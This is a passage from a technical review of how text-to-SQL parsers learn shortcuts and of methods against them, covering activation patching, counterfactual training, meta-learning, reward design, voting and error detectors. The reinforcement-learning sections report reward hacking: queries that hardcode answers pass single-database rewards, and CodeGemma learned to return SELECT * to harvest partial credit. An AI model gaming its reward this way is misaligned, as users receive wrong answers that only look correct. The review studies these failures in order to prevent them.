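Here ℓ measures how well the model does, for instance by the score it gives the correct column. If ℓ is 5 for the clean prompt, 1 for the corrupted one and 2 after patching, L is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. L is near 0 when the edge is essential and near 1 when it hardly matters.

Patching every edge separately takes a long time. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of an edge from a gradient:

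Δ = (e_d − e_c) · ∇ₑL

where e_c and e_d are the edge's values in the clean and corrupted runs. One gradient calculation gives estimates for all the edges. But the estimate assumes that L changes in a straight line, so it can miss an important edge where the gradient happens to be flat, the same weakness that integrated gradients was designed to avoid.

For each feature, such as the table name in the question, the team used 15 batches of 100 prompt pairs and took the top ten edges from each batch. They kept the edges that recurred across batches, identified the attention heads those edges connect, and set the output of all other heads to zero. The models in this table had trained on synonyms, and the last column gives the average for random selections of similar size:

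| Model | Test questions | Parts kept | Accuracy recovered | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, trained on level 1 | Level 1 | 14 of 32 heads | 85.4% | 54.6% |
| TinyStories, trained on level 3 | Level 1 | 19 of 32 heads | 97.6% | 82.8% |
| TinyStories, trained on level 3 | Level 3 | 18 of 32 heads | 78.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5, trained on level 1 | Level 1 | 14 of 24 layers | 71.6% | 30.0% |

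A circuit's high score has to be compared with the score of randomly chosen heads. The second circuit recovers 97.6%, only 15 points more than a random choice, while the first circuit leads by 31 points. Replacing the other heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros produced much smaller circuits, including one with four heads and 93.7% accuracy. Random circuits of the same size did about as well, so these small circuits explain little.

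Even the first circuit shows only which heads are sufficient, not what rule they carry out. The test questions appear to come from the version with exact names. If so, the 85.4% doesn't show that these 14 heads can match a synonym to its column, because they could get the same result by copying names.

The method worked less well on the larger models. Many of their most important edges involved the layers that process each token separately, not attention heads, and keeping only the selected heads recovered just 5% to 10% of accuracy. The team therefore kept every layer that contained an important head. That was more than half of Qwen2.5, too much to explain how the model selects a column.

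Activation patching also gave quite different results for prompts of the same type, even when every table had three columns and every question asked for the first one. A circuit found by combining hundreds of prompts may not describe how the model handles any one of them.

### Attention in larger models

More recently, in *AttnLink*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied attention in larger language models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters. They gave each model a question, the schema and a list of columns, and told it to copy one relevant column. Before the model wrote anything, they measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to each column in the list, and ranked the columns by that amount.

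They scored the rankings by average precision, which averages the precision at each relevant column's position. If a query needs two columns, ranked first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. With a single attention head and no further training, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 92.3% on Spider, 79.8% on BIRD and 67.8% on a harder set of 135 questions from Spider 2.0.

The same head gave the best ranking on all three datasets. Song and colleagues suggest that it captures a general link between questions and schemas rather than patterns specific to one dataset. But a head that matched words to column names would also work on all three, since such matches are useful in each. Running the test on Spider-Syn, which removes many of these matches, would help separate the two explanations.

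High attention to a column also doesn't prove that the model will use that column when it writes SQL. Song and colleagues describe attention as an "operational rather than causal signal", and their prompt asks for a column name instead of a query. Researchers could test for a causal role by switching off the attention head while the model writes SQL and counting how often the selected columns change.

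Even causal tests can fail to separate a shortcut from a sound rule when applied to one answer at a time. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) intervened on the internal states of general language models and found that true answers and false answers based on associations can follow nearly identical pathways. The same may happen in a parser that always links "name" to the Name column, whether the user asks for a singer's name or a song's.

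Activation patching could test this with the two questions. A researcher would run the parser on the question about the singer's name and insert the vectors for "song" from the other question, trying one layer at a time. If the parser still selected Name in every run, and also selected it for the unaltered song question, the word "song" would probably have no effect on its choice.

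## Training methods and output checks against shortcuts

If a parser ignores the word "song" when choosing a column, one remedy is to train it on more questions in which that word decides the answer. Synonym training and training on varied schemas work this way, and each targets a cue that researchers had already identified. Other methods, which don't depend on a single cue, change the training data or objective, or check the query after the parser writes it. Most experiments on these other methods measured overall accuracy and didn't count shortcut errors separately.

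### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two nearly identical questions whose correct queries differ in a known way. "How many singers have sold 900 songs?" needs COUNT, while "How many songs has singer 1 sold?" needs the songs_sold column. A parser that translates "how many" as COUNT gets only the first right, so training on both penalizes this rule.

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SQLoom*, generate such data automatically. They start from an ordinary question and its gold query and proceed in four steps:

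1. GPT-4 changes one element of the question and writes two queries for the new version. The first updates every clause that the change affects, and the second updates only the clause that GPT-4 edited.
2. A program looks for a small database on which the two queries return different results. If it finds none, it discards the example.
3. GPT-4 translates the first query back into a question and judges whether this has the same meaning as the edited one.
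4. Training makes the first query more likely relative to the second, but only at the places where they differ.

One of their examples uses a college database in which the takes table lists each student's courses and the section table lists each course's sections. Suppose the original question asks how many courses each student takes, so COUNT(*) on the takes table is enough. The edited question asks only about courses with a lab section. Written out in full, the fully updated query is

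```sql
SELECT T.id, COUNT(DISTINCT T.course_id)
FROM takes AS T JOIN section AS S ON T.course_id = S.course_id
WHERE S.type = 'lab'
GROUP BY T.id
```

The partly updated query has the same join and condition but keeps COUNT(*). For a student who takes one course with two lab sections, the join produces two rows, so COUNT(*) returns 2 while the correct query returns 1. If every course in the database has at most one lab section, the two queries return the same result, which is why the second step needs a new database. The search resembles SpotIt's but randomly changes real data instead of using a solver.

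For a pair like this, the training loss is

ℓ = −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is a constant that Fu and colleagues set to 0.1. The score r⁺ is log(p/p₀), where p is the probability the model now gives to the part of the correct query that differs from the wrong one, and p₀ is the probability it gave that part before this stage of training. The score r⁻ is the same for the wrong query. Both scores start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. If the model doubles the probability of the correct part and halves that of the wrong part, r⁺ − r⁻ is 2 log 2 = 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63. Ordinary training only raises the probability of the correct query, and its loss covers every word, so a wrong aggregate of one or two words adds little to it.

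SQLoom has two other kinds of contrast. One teaches the model which words SQL's grammar and the schema allow next. The other keeps the question the same and replaces one decision in the gold query with a mistake the model often makes, such as choosing a similar column. This second kind is more relevant to errors in the SELECT clause. After ordinary fine-tuning, wrong columns were the model's most common error on all but the easiest Spider questions.

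### What SQLoom improved

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and compared its execution accuracy with that of much larger systems:

| System | Underlying model | Spider development set | Spider test set | BIRD development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLoom | 1.7 billion parameters | 88.7% | 89.2% | 73.4% |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 | 7 billion parameters | not reported | 88.8% | 68.9% |
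| SQL-R1 | 7 billion parameters | 87.6% | 88.7% | 66.6% |
| JOLT-SQL | 7 billion parameters | 87.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% |
| CogSQL | GPT-4 | 85.4% | 86.4% | 59.6% |

Qwen3-1.7B scored 62.9% on Spider's development set without any training. The BIRD score is surprisingly high for such a small model, especially because SQLoom doesn't use the outside knowledge that BIRD supplies with its questions.

The comparison is hard to judge because, in the final stage, the model also receives the three most similar question-query pairs from the same database. These pairs could reveal which columns the database's annotators usually return. The test databases aren't in the training data, and Fu and colleagues don't explain where the pairs for those databases come from. This stage added between 0.7 and 2.1 points on Spider's test set, depending on the difficulty of the question, and SQLoom's lead there is only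 0.4 points.

The ablations are better evidence for the contrasts, since they compare versions of the same system. Replacing the contrasts with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on Spider's test set and 10.3 points on BIRD. SQLoom's accuracy also depends on training on corrected versions of the model's own mistakes. Removing those corrections lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on Spider and 17.2 on BIRD.

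None of these results counts shortcut errors. The closest test uses Spider-DK, Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic, on which SQLoom scored at most 0.6 points lower than on Spider's development set. Systems that call a large language model several times per question lost 8.8 to 12.1 points on Spider-DK, so SQLoom seems to depend much less on matching words than they do. But its input also includes written descriptions of the tables, which could supply some of the missing vocabulary. The ablations cover only Spider and BIRD, not these three variants.

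The project also produced a corrected version of Spider's training data. Fu and colleagues found 378 faulty annotations, including 71 vague questions whose gold query returns extra columns and 37 whose gold query leaves some out. Training on queries with extra columns can teach a parser to return columns nobody requested. Training on the corrected data raised accuracy by 1.2 and 1.4 points on the official Spider sets, whose labels Fu and colleagues left unchanged.

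### New correlations in edited data

Feder and colleagues warn that counterfactual examples can introduce new spurious correlations. For instance, annotators asked to rewrite sentences without negation may all use the same alternative wording, which becomes the new cue. Replacing keywords from a list has a similar problem when the list is incomplete.

SQLoom could create such a cue. Its edits come from one language model and follow six patterns, such as adding a join or changing "more than" to "at least". If most of the added joins appear with COUNT(DISTINCT course_id), a parser may learn to count distinct courses whenever a question mentions sections. It would then answer "How many lab sections are open to each student?" incorrectly, returning 1 instead of 2 for the student with one course and two lab sections.

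The program's check can't prevent this. It can't catch every faulty example either, because a difference in results proves that two queries aren't equivalent but doesn't show which one is right. If GPT-4 wrote a wrong query as the fully updated version and then accepted it, training would push the parser towards the wrong answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that the correct queries are right is weaker than the evidence that the two queries differ.

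None of SQLoom's six patterns turns a question that needs a count into one that needs a stored number, so the edits don't directly target the "how many" rule. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct method for text classifiers. It finds words that probably act as shortcuts, keeps them in the text, and changes the rest so that a different label becomes correct. For text-to-SQL, this would mean writing "how many" questions about stored totals.

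Finding the right words may take more than one model. Jin and colleagues compared four classifiers and found that the words that mattered most were rarely the same for all four. In long film reviews, the overlap among all four was only 7% to 9%, depending on the attribution method, although there was usually a match between at least two. Examples designed to break one parser's shortcut may therefore do little for another. Their experiments covered tasks such as sentiment analysis and natural language inference, not text-to-SQL.

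### Meta-learning for unseen databases

Spider's training questions come from 146 databases, and a cue that helps on some of them may mislead on others. Wang, Lapata and Titov (2020), in *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, used this variation between databases to train a parser without editing any questions. At each step, their method, DG-MAML, picks two non-overlapping groups of databases. One group (the source) stands in for the training data, and the other (the target) stands in for the unseen test databases.

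The method first takes a trial step that lowers the source loss L_s:

θ′ = θ − α g_s

where θ is the parser's parameters, g_s is the gradient of the source loss, and α is the step size. It then measures the target loss L_t at the new parameters θ′ and updates the original parameters to reduce L_s(θ) + L_t(θ′). A trial step that helps on the source databases but hurts on the target databases raises this sum. For a small step, the sum is approximately

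L_s + L_t − α(g_s · g_t)

where g_t is the gradient of the target loss and both losses are measured at θ. Ordinary training on both groups minimises only the first two terms. The third favours parameters for which the two groups call for similar changes.

Suppose α is 0.1 and a parser has two parameters. The first controls how strongly it links the word "age" to a column called age, and the second controls how strongly it prefers name when the question is unclear. If both gradients are (1, 2), their dot product is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the last term lowers the objective by 0.5. If the target gradient is (1, −2) instead, the dot product is 1 − 4 = −3, and the last term raises the objective by 0.3. In the second case, the gradients have the same sign for the first parameter but opposite signs for the second, so a stronger preference for name would help on one group and hurt on the other.

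DG-MAML only works against cues that vary between databases. If "how many" goes with COUNT in nearly all of them, the source and target gradients both strengthen that association, so DG-MAML reinforces it just as it would a sound rule.

Wang and colleagues added DG-MAML to a version of RAT-SQL. These are the exact match scores, on the development sets unless the table says otherwise:

| Dataset and parser | Standard training | DG-MAML |
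|---|---|---|
| Spider, no BERT | 56.4% | 58.5% |
| Spider, BERT | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Spider test set, BERT | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| Spider, no BERT and no match labels (three runs) | 38.2% | 43.5% |
| Chinese Spider, no BERT | 31.0% | 35.5% |
| Chinese Spider, multilingual BERT | 47.0% | 50.1% |

DG-MAML raised the parser's score by about two points when it could match question words to column names. The gain was larger on Chinese Spider, where the questions are in Chinese and the schemas in English, so the words can't match. Although these parsers are now far behind the best systems, the results suggest that DG-MAML helped most when the parser had to learn the link between questions and columns for itself.

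DG-MAML also raised accuracy by 1.1 points when the training and test questions came from the same databases. Training takes more computation because the final update needs second derivatives. A simpler version that leaves them out trains twice as fast but gives about half the gain on Spider. Averaged over three runs, it raised accuracy from 55.6% to 56.8%, while the full version reached 58.0%.

Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a parser's internal vectors which columns belong in the query. On Spider, the probe's precision rose from 70.0% to 73.8% when the vectors came from the DG-MAML parser, while recall barely changed, from 70.4% to 70.6%. The probe therefore picked fewer irrelevant columns, but the parser itself may not use the information the probe found in the vectors, and the study didn't test for shortcut errors.

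### Standard debiasing methods

DG-MAML leaves the "how many" rule in place because exceptions to it are rare everywhere. Three standard methods deal with rare exceptions by changing the weight of each training question. The constructed example about singers shows how they would work. In 25 of its 26 questions, "how many" calls for COUNT, and in the other, about Adele's sales, it calls for a stored number.

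Reweighting repeats the rare kind of example or multiplies its loss. If the Adele question is weighted 25 times as heavily, a parser that can't tell the two uses apart minimizes its loss by giving COUNT a probability of 1/2 instead of 25/26.

Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. If a parser still can't tell the two uses apart, its best choice is a probability of 1/2, which gives the worst group a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Learning the exception would reduce that loss to zero. Under ordinary training, learning the exception would reduce the average loss over all 101 questions by only 0.04, so there is much less pressure on the parser to use anything beyond "how many".

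A product of experts adds a second model that receives only the suspected cue. During training, the system multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the cue model gives COUNT a probability of 25/26, and the parser has no preference yet between COUNT and the stored number. Each of the 25 counting questions then produces a gradient of size 1/26, so their combined gradient is the same size as the 25/26 from the Adele question, the one exception. After training, the system uses only the parser.

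All three methods make the parser treat "how many" as neutral, which is a drawback for questions such as "How many singers are there?" that have few other words to go on. A large weight on one example can also make the parser memorise it, for instance by always selecting songs_sold when the question mentions Adele. Jin and colleagues similarly say that reweighting can introduce new biases by overemphasising irrelevant features.

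These methods also require someone to identify the cue or the groups. Feder and colleagues explain that methods of this general type need either labels for the suspected factor or data from several known environments, possibly a very large number of them. Text-to-SQL datasets record which database each question belongs to, so the databases could serve as environments. For default columns, the cue model could be a parser trained on schemas without questions, as in a partial-input test. The calculations above show only what each method would encourage a parser to learn, not whether a real parser would learn it. None of the parsers discussed in this section uses these methods.

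### Rewards for the right result

In reinforcement learning, the parser writes several queries for a question, the system runs them, and training makes the queries with high rewards more likely. The parser doesn't have to copy the gold query. *Reward Blindness* (2026) describes the simplest reward, execution accuracy for a single question, which is 1 if the query returns the same result as the gold query and 0 otherwise. Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 and SQL-R1 use this reward.

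An execution-based reward penalises some shortcut errors, such as using COUNT(*) in the query about Adele's sales. But like execution accuracy, it accepts a wrong query that happens to return the right result. COUNT(country) can therefore earn the full reward for counting singers, and training can reinforce the error.

Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, give an example from their own parser. Asked how many different customers bought groceries in 2025, the parser counted orders instead of customers. Each buyer in the database had placed one order, so both counts were 10. In a changed copy of the database, two customers had placed five orders between them. The correct answer was then 12, but the parser's query returned 15.

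Rai and colleagues therefore tested a reward that also runs each query on hidden copies of the database and gives full credit only if every result matches. Some copies change the correct answer, for example by adding customers. Others keep the answer but add rows, such as a cancelled order that the query should leave out, to expose a particular mistake. Before training, they applied the rewards to 1,814 realistic wrong queries, 2,839 queries designed to cheat and 2,847 correct queries. Some of the cheating queries contained the answer as a fixed value.

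| Reward | Wrong queries that earn full reward | Cheating queries that earn full reward | Correct queries that lose reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One database | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0% |
| The same database and hidden copies | 16.8% | 1.9% | 0% |

The check in the table's first row compares complete result rows, including duplicates. When the comparison ignored duplicate rows, as BIRD's does, 37.5% of the wrong queries earned full reward, including all 203 that left out a necessary DISTINCT.

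A larger database caught more of the ordinary mistakes than the copies did. With 150 customers, as many as in the original and two copies together, it let only 7.8% of the wrong queries pass. But it still rewarded every query that returned a fixed answer, so it doesn't replace the copies.

Rai and colleagues next tested whether the better reward trains a better parser. They trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model on each reward, with three random seeds. The multi-database reward was proportional to the share of database copies on which the query matched, provided that it also matched on the original. On their own test set, accuracy was 8.4% with this reward and 11.7% with the single-database reward. On Spider, the figures were 29.3% and 27.8%. Neither difference is reliable, because its sign varied between seeds. Accuracy with the multi-database reward differed from accuracy with the single-database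 reward by −3.7, +1.2 and −7.2 points on their own test set, and by +1.9, −0.5 and +3.3 points on Spider.

The likely reason is that the rewards differed on only 5% to 7% of the queries the parser wrote during training. The experiment was also small, with 60 training steps and a single synthetic schema. Its wrong queries mostly concern duplicates, joins, missing filters and outdated records, so the results don't show whether hidden copies would discourage shortcuts in the SELECT clause.

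Shortcuts that a parser follows consistently are also harder to correct with rewards. Rai and colleagues used GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares the rewards of several queries for the same question. It scores each query by subtracting the group's average reward from the query's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of six queries get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the two rewarded queries score about +1.41 and the others −0.71. If all six contain the same shortcut error, they receive the same reward and all score zero. Training on that question then doesn't improve the parser, however well the reward detects the error. Another method, such as training on counterfactual pairs, first has to get the parser to produce at least one correct query.

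### Rewards that create extra columns

A reward that gives only 1 or 0 provides no guidance when every query is wrong, so some systems give partial credit. The composite reward that *Reward Blindness* attributes to a system called Reasoning-SQL is

R = α R_exec + β₁ R_schema + β₂ R_ngram + β₃ R_syntax + β₄ R_judge

R_exec is the all-or-nothing reward for returning the right result. The other terms score the query's tables and columns, its overlap in wording with the gold query, and whether its syntax is valid, and one term is a language model's assessment of the query. The constants are weights. Scoring the columns could penalise COUNT(country) even when the result is right, since the gold query doesn't use that column. The overlap term also rewards a parser for copying the annotators' habits.

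Partial credit can itself teach a model a shortcut. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) trained the language model CodeGemma with a reward that included partial credit for partly correct results. One question asked for the city where an athlete had won the most medals. CodeGemma learned to join all the relevant tables and write SELECT *, which returned every medal she had won, along with the cities, tournaments and formats. The result included the correct city, so the query earned partial credit. Training reinforced this behaviour because the same query worked for other athletes once CodeGemma changed the name.

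This is a clear example of partial dependence on the question, because the model used the question to find the athlete but ignored the part specifying what to return about her. The reward caused this behavior but was not sufficient on its own, since a second model, SQLCoder, didn't develop it. An all-or-nothing execution reward would have given these queries zero.

### Instructions against extra columns

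Extra columns also appear without any such reward, and an instruction in the prompt can reduce them. In *C3*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT often selected columns that were relevant to the question but not required, particularly when the question involved quantities. In one example, the query had to sort years by how many rows each had. ChatGPT returned Year and COUNT(*), while the gold query returns only Year.

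To address this, they told the model not to select columns that the question doesn't explicitly request. They also began the prompt with an invented conversation in which ChatGPT receives advice about its habits, including to leave COUNT(*) out of the SELECT clause when the query needs it only for sorting. Reasoning that irrelevant schema items make irrelevant output more likely, they shortened the schema to the four most relevant tables and five columns from each. But the model can't select a needed column if it isn't among those five.

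C3 as a whole reached 81.8% execution accuracy on Spider's development set, compared with 72.3% for an earlier ChatGPT method that also used no worked examples, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of C3's instructions. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) reports that the instructions reduced errors with extra or wrong columns by 11%. That figure measures column errors directly, but it is second-hand, and the paper comes from Cube, a company with a commercial interest in the subject.

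The advice to select fewer columns changes the output without changing what caused the extra ones. Spider's conventions may also be part of the problem, as with Codex's extra columns, since a user who asks for the busiest year might be glad to see the count. The advice also doesn't help a parser that has chosen the wrong column or written COUNT in place of songs_sold.

### Why voting can't remove a shared bias

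Dong and colleagues also used voting. ChatGPT wrote 20 queries for each question, and the system ran them, discarded those that failed, and grouped the rest by result. It then chose a query from the largest group. Voting by result avoids splitting the vote between queries that are written differently but return the same result.

Voting makes the output more stable. In 30 separate runs without voting, fewer than 65% of Spider's development questions got a correct query every time. Many others got one in only some runs, and voting can help with those.

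It can't help when most of the samples contain the same error. Suppose the model writes five independent queries, each of which has a 0.6 chance of using COUNT where the question needs songs_sold and is otherwise correct. The probability that at least three of the five are wrong is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

Voting increases the frequency of whatever the model does most of the time. Here it has raised the error rate from 60% to 68%, and with 21 queries the rate would be about 83%. If each query had a 30% chance of the error, a vote among five would reduce the rate to 16%.

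When the wrong queries return many different results, the correct result can win with well under half the votes. Shortcut errors instead put their votes on one wrong result, because the same cue leads to the same wrong query. Voting also groups COUNT(country) with COUNT(id) whenever they return the same number, so it may pick the wrong one. C3's experiments measured overall accuracy and don't show how often the majority shared a shortcut.

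### Trained error detectors

A separate model can check the query instead. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing*, trained a detector that reads a question and a query and estimates the probability that the query is correct. It builds on CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, and uses the grammatical structure of the question and the query.

The detector must be trained on realistic errors, but a parser makes few errors on the questions it was trained on. Chen and colleagues therefore split Spider's training databases into two halves, trained a parser on each half and collected its queries for the other. In tests with the parser NatSQL, a detector trained on these errors was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 79.0% for one trained on errors from databases the parser had already seen.

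They compared the detector with two measures of the parser's own uncertainty. One was the probability the parser gave to its query, and the other was how much that probability varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. All three parsers were overconfident, so these measures missed most of the errors:

| Parser | Wrong queries flagged, better uncertainty measure | Wrong queries flagged, detector | Share of the detector's flags that were right |
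|---|---|---|---|
| SmBoP | 25.3% | 44.4% | 56.7% |
| RESDSQL | 16.2% | 37.0% | 61.7% |
| NatSQL | 36.1% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

The detector is a clear improvement, but it still missed more than half the errors for two of the parsers. To be right 95% of the time, a system with the detector could answer only about 400 to 520 of the roughly 1,000 test questions. Using the detector to choose among a parser's candidate queries raised accuracy only for NatSQL, from 71.3% to 72.5%. Accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.2% for SmBoP and from 77.9% to 75.7% for RESDSQL.

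Newer models also make many mistakes when judging whether a query is correct. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite NL2SQL-Bugs, a benchmark of 2,018 examples on which the best language models classified queries as right or wrong with 75.16% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues measured errors of all kinds together, so their results don't show how well the detector finds shortcut errors. It is likely to miss some of them for two reasons. First, they note that the detector's training data may inherit the biases of the parser that produced them. Second, in the constructed example, 25 of the 26 queries that translate "how many" as COUNT are correct, so a detector trained on them would learn to accept that combination, including for the question about Adele's sales.

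The detector's input also omits the schema, because adding the table and column names made it less accurate in early experiments. It can detect that a query lacks something the question mentions, but not whether the database has a better column. For Codex's song query, the input would show that the query returns Name and Song_release_year, but not that the table also has a column called song_name.
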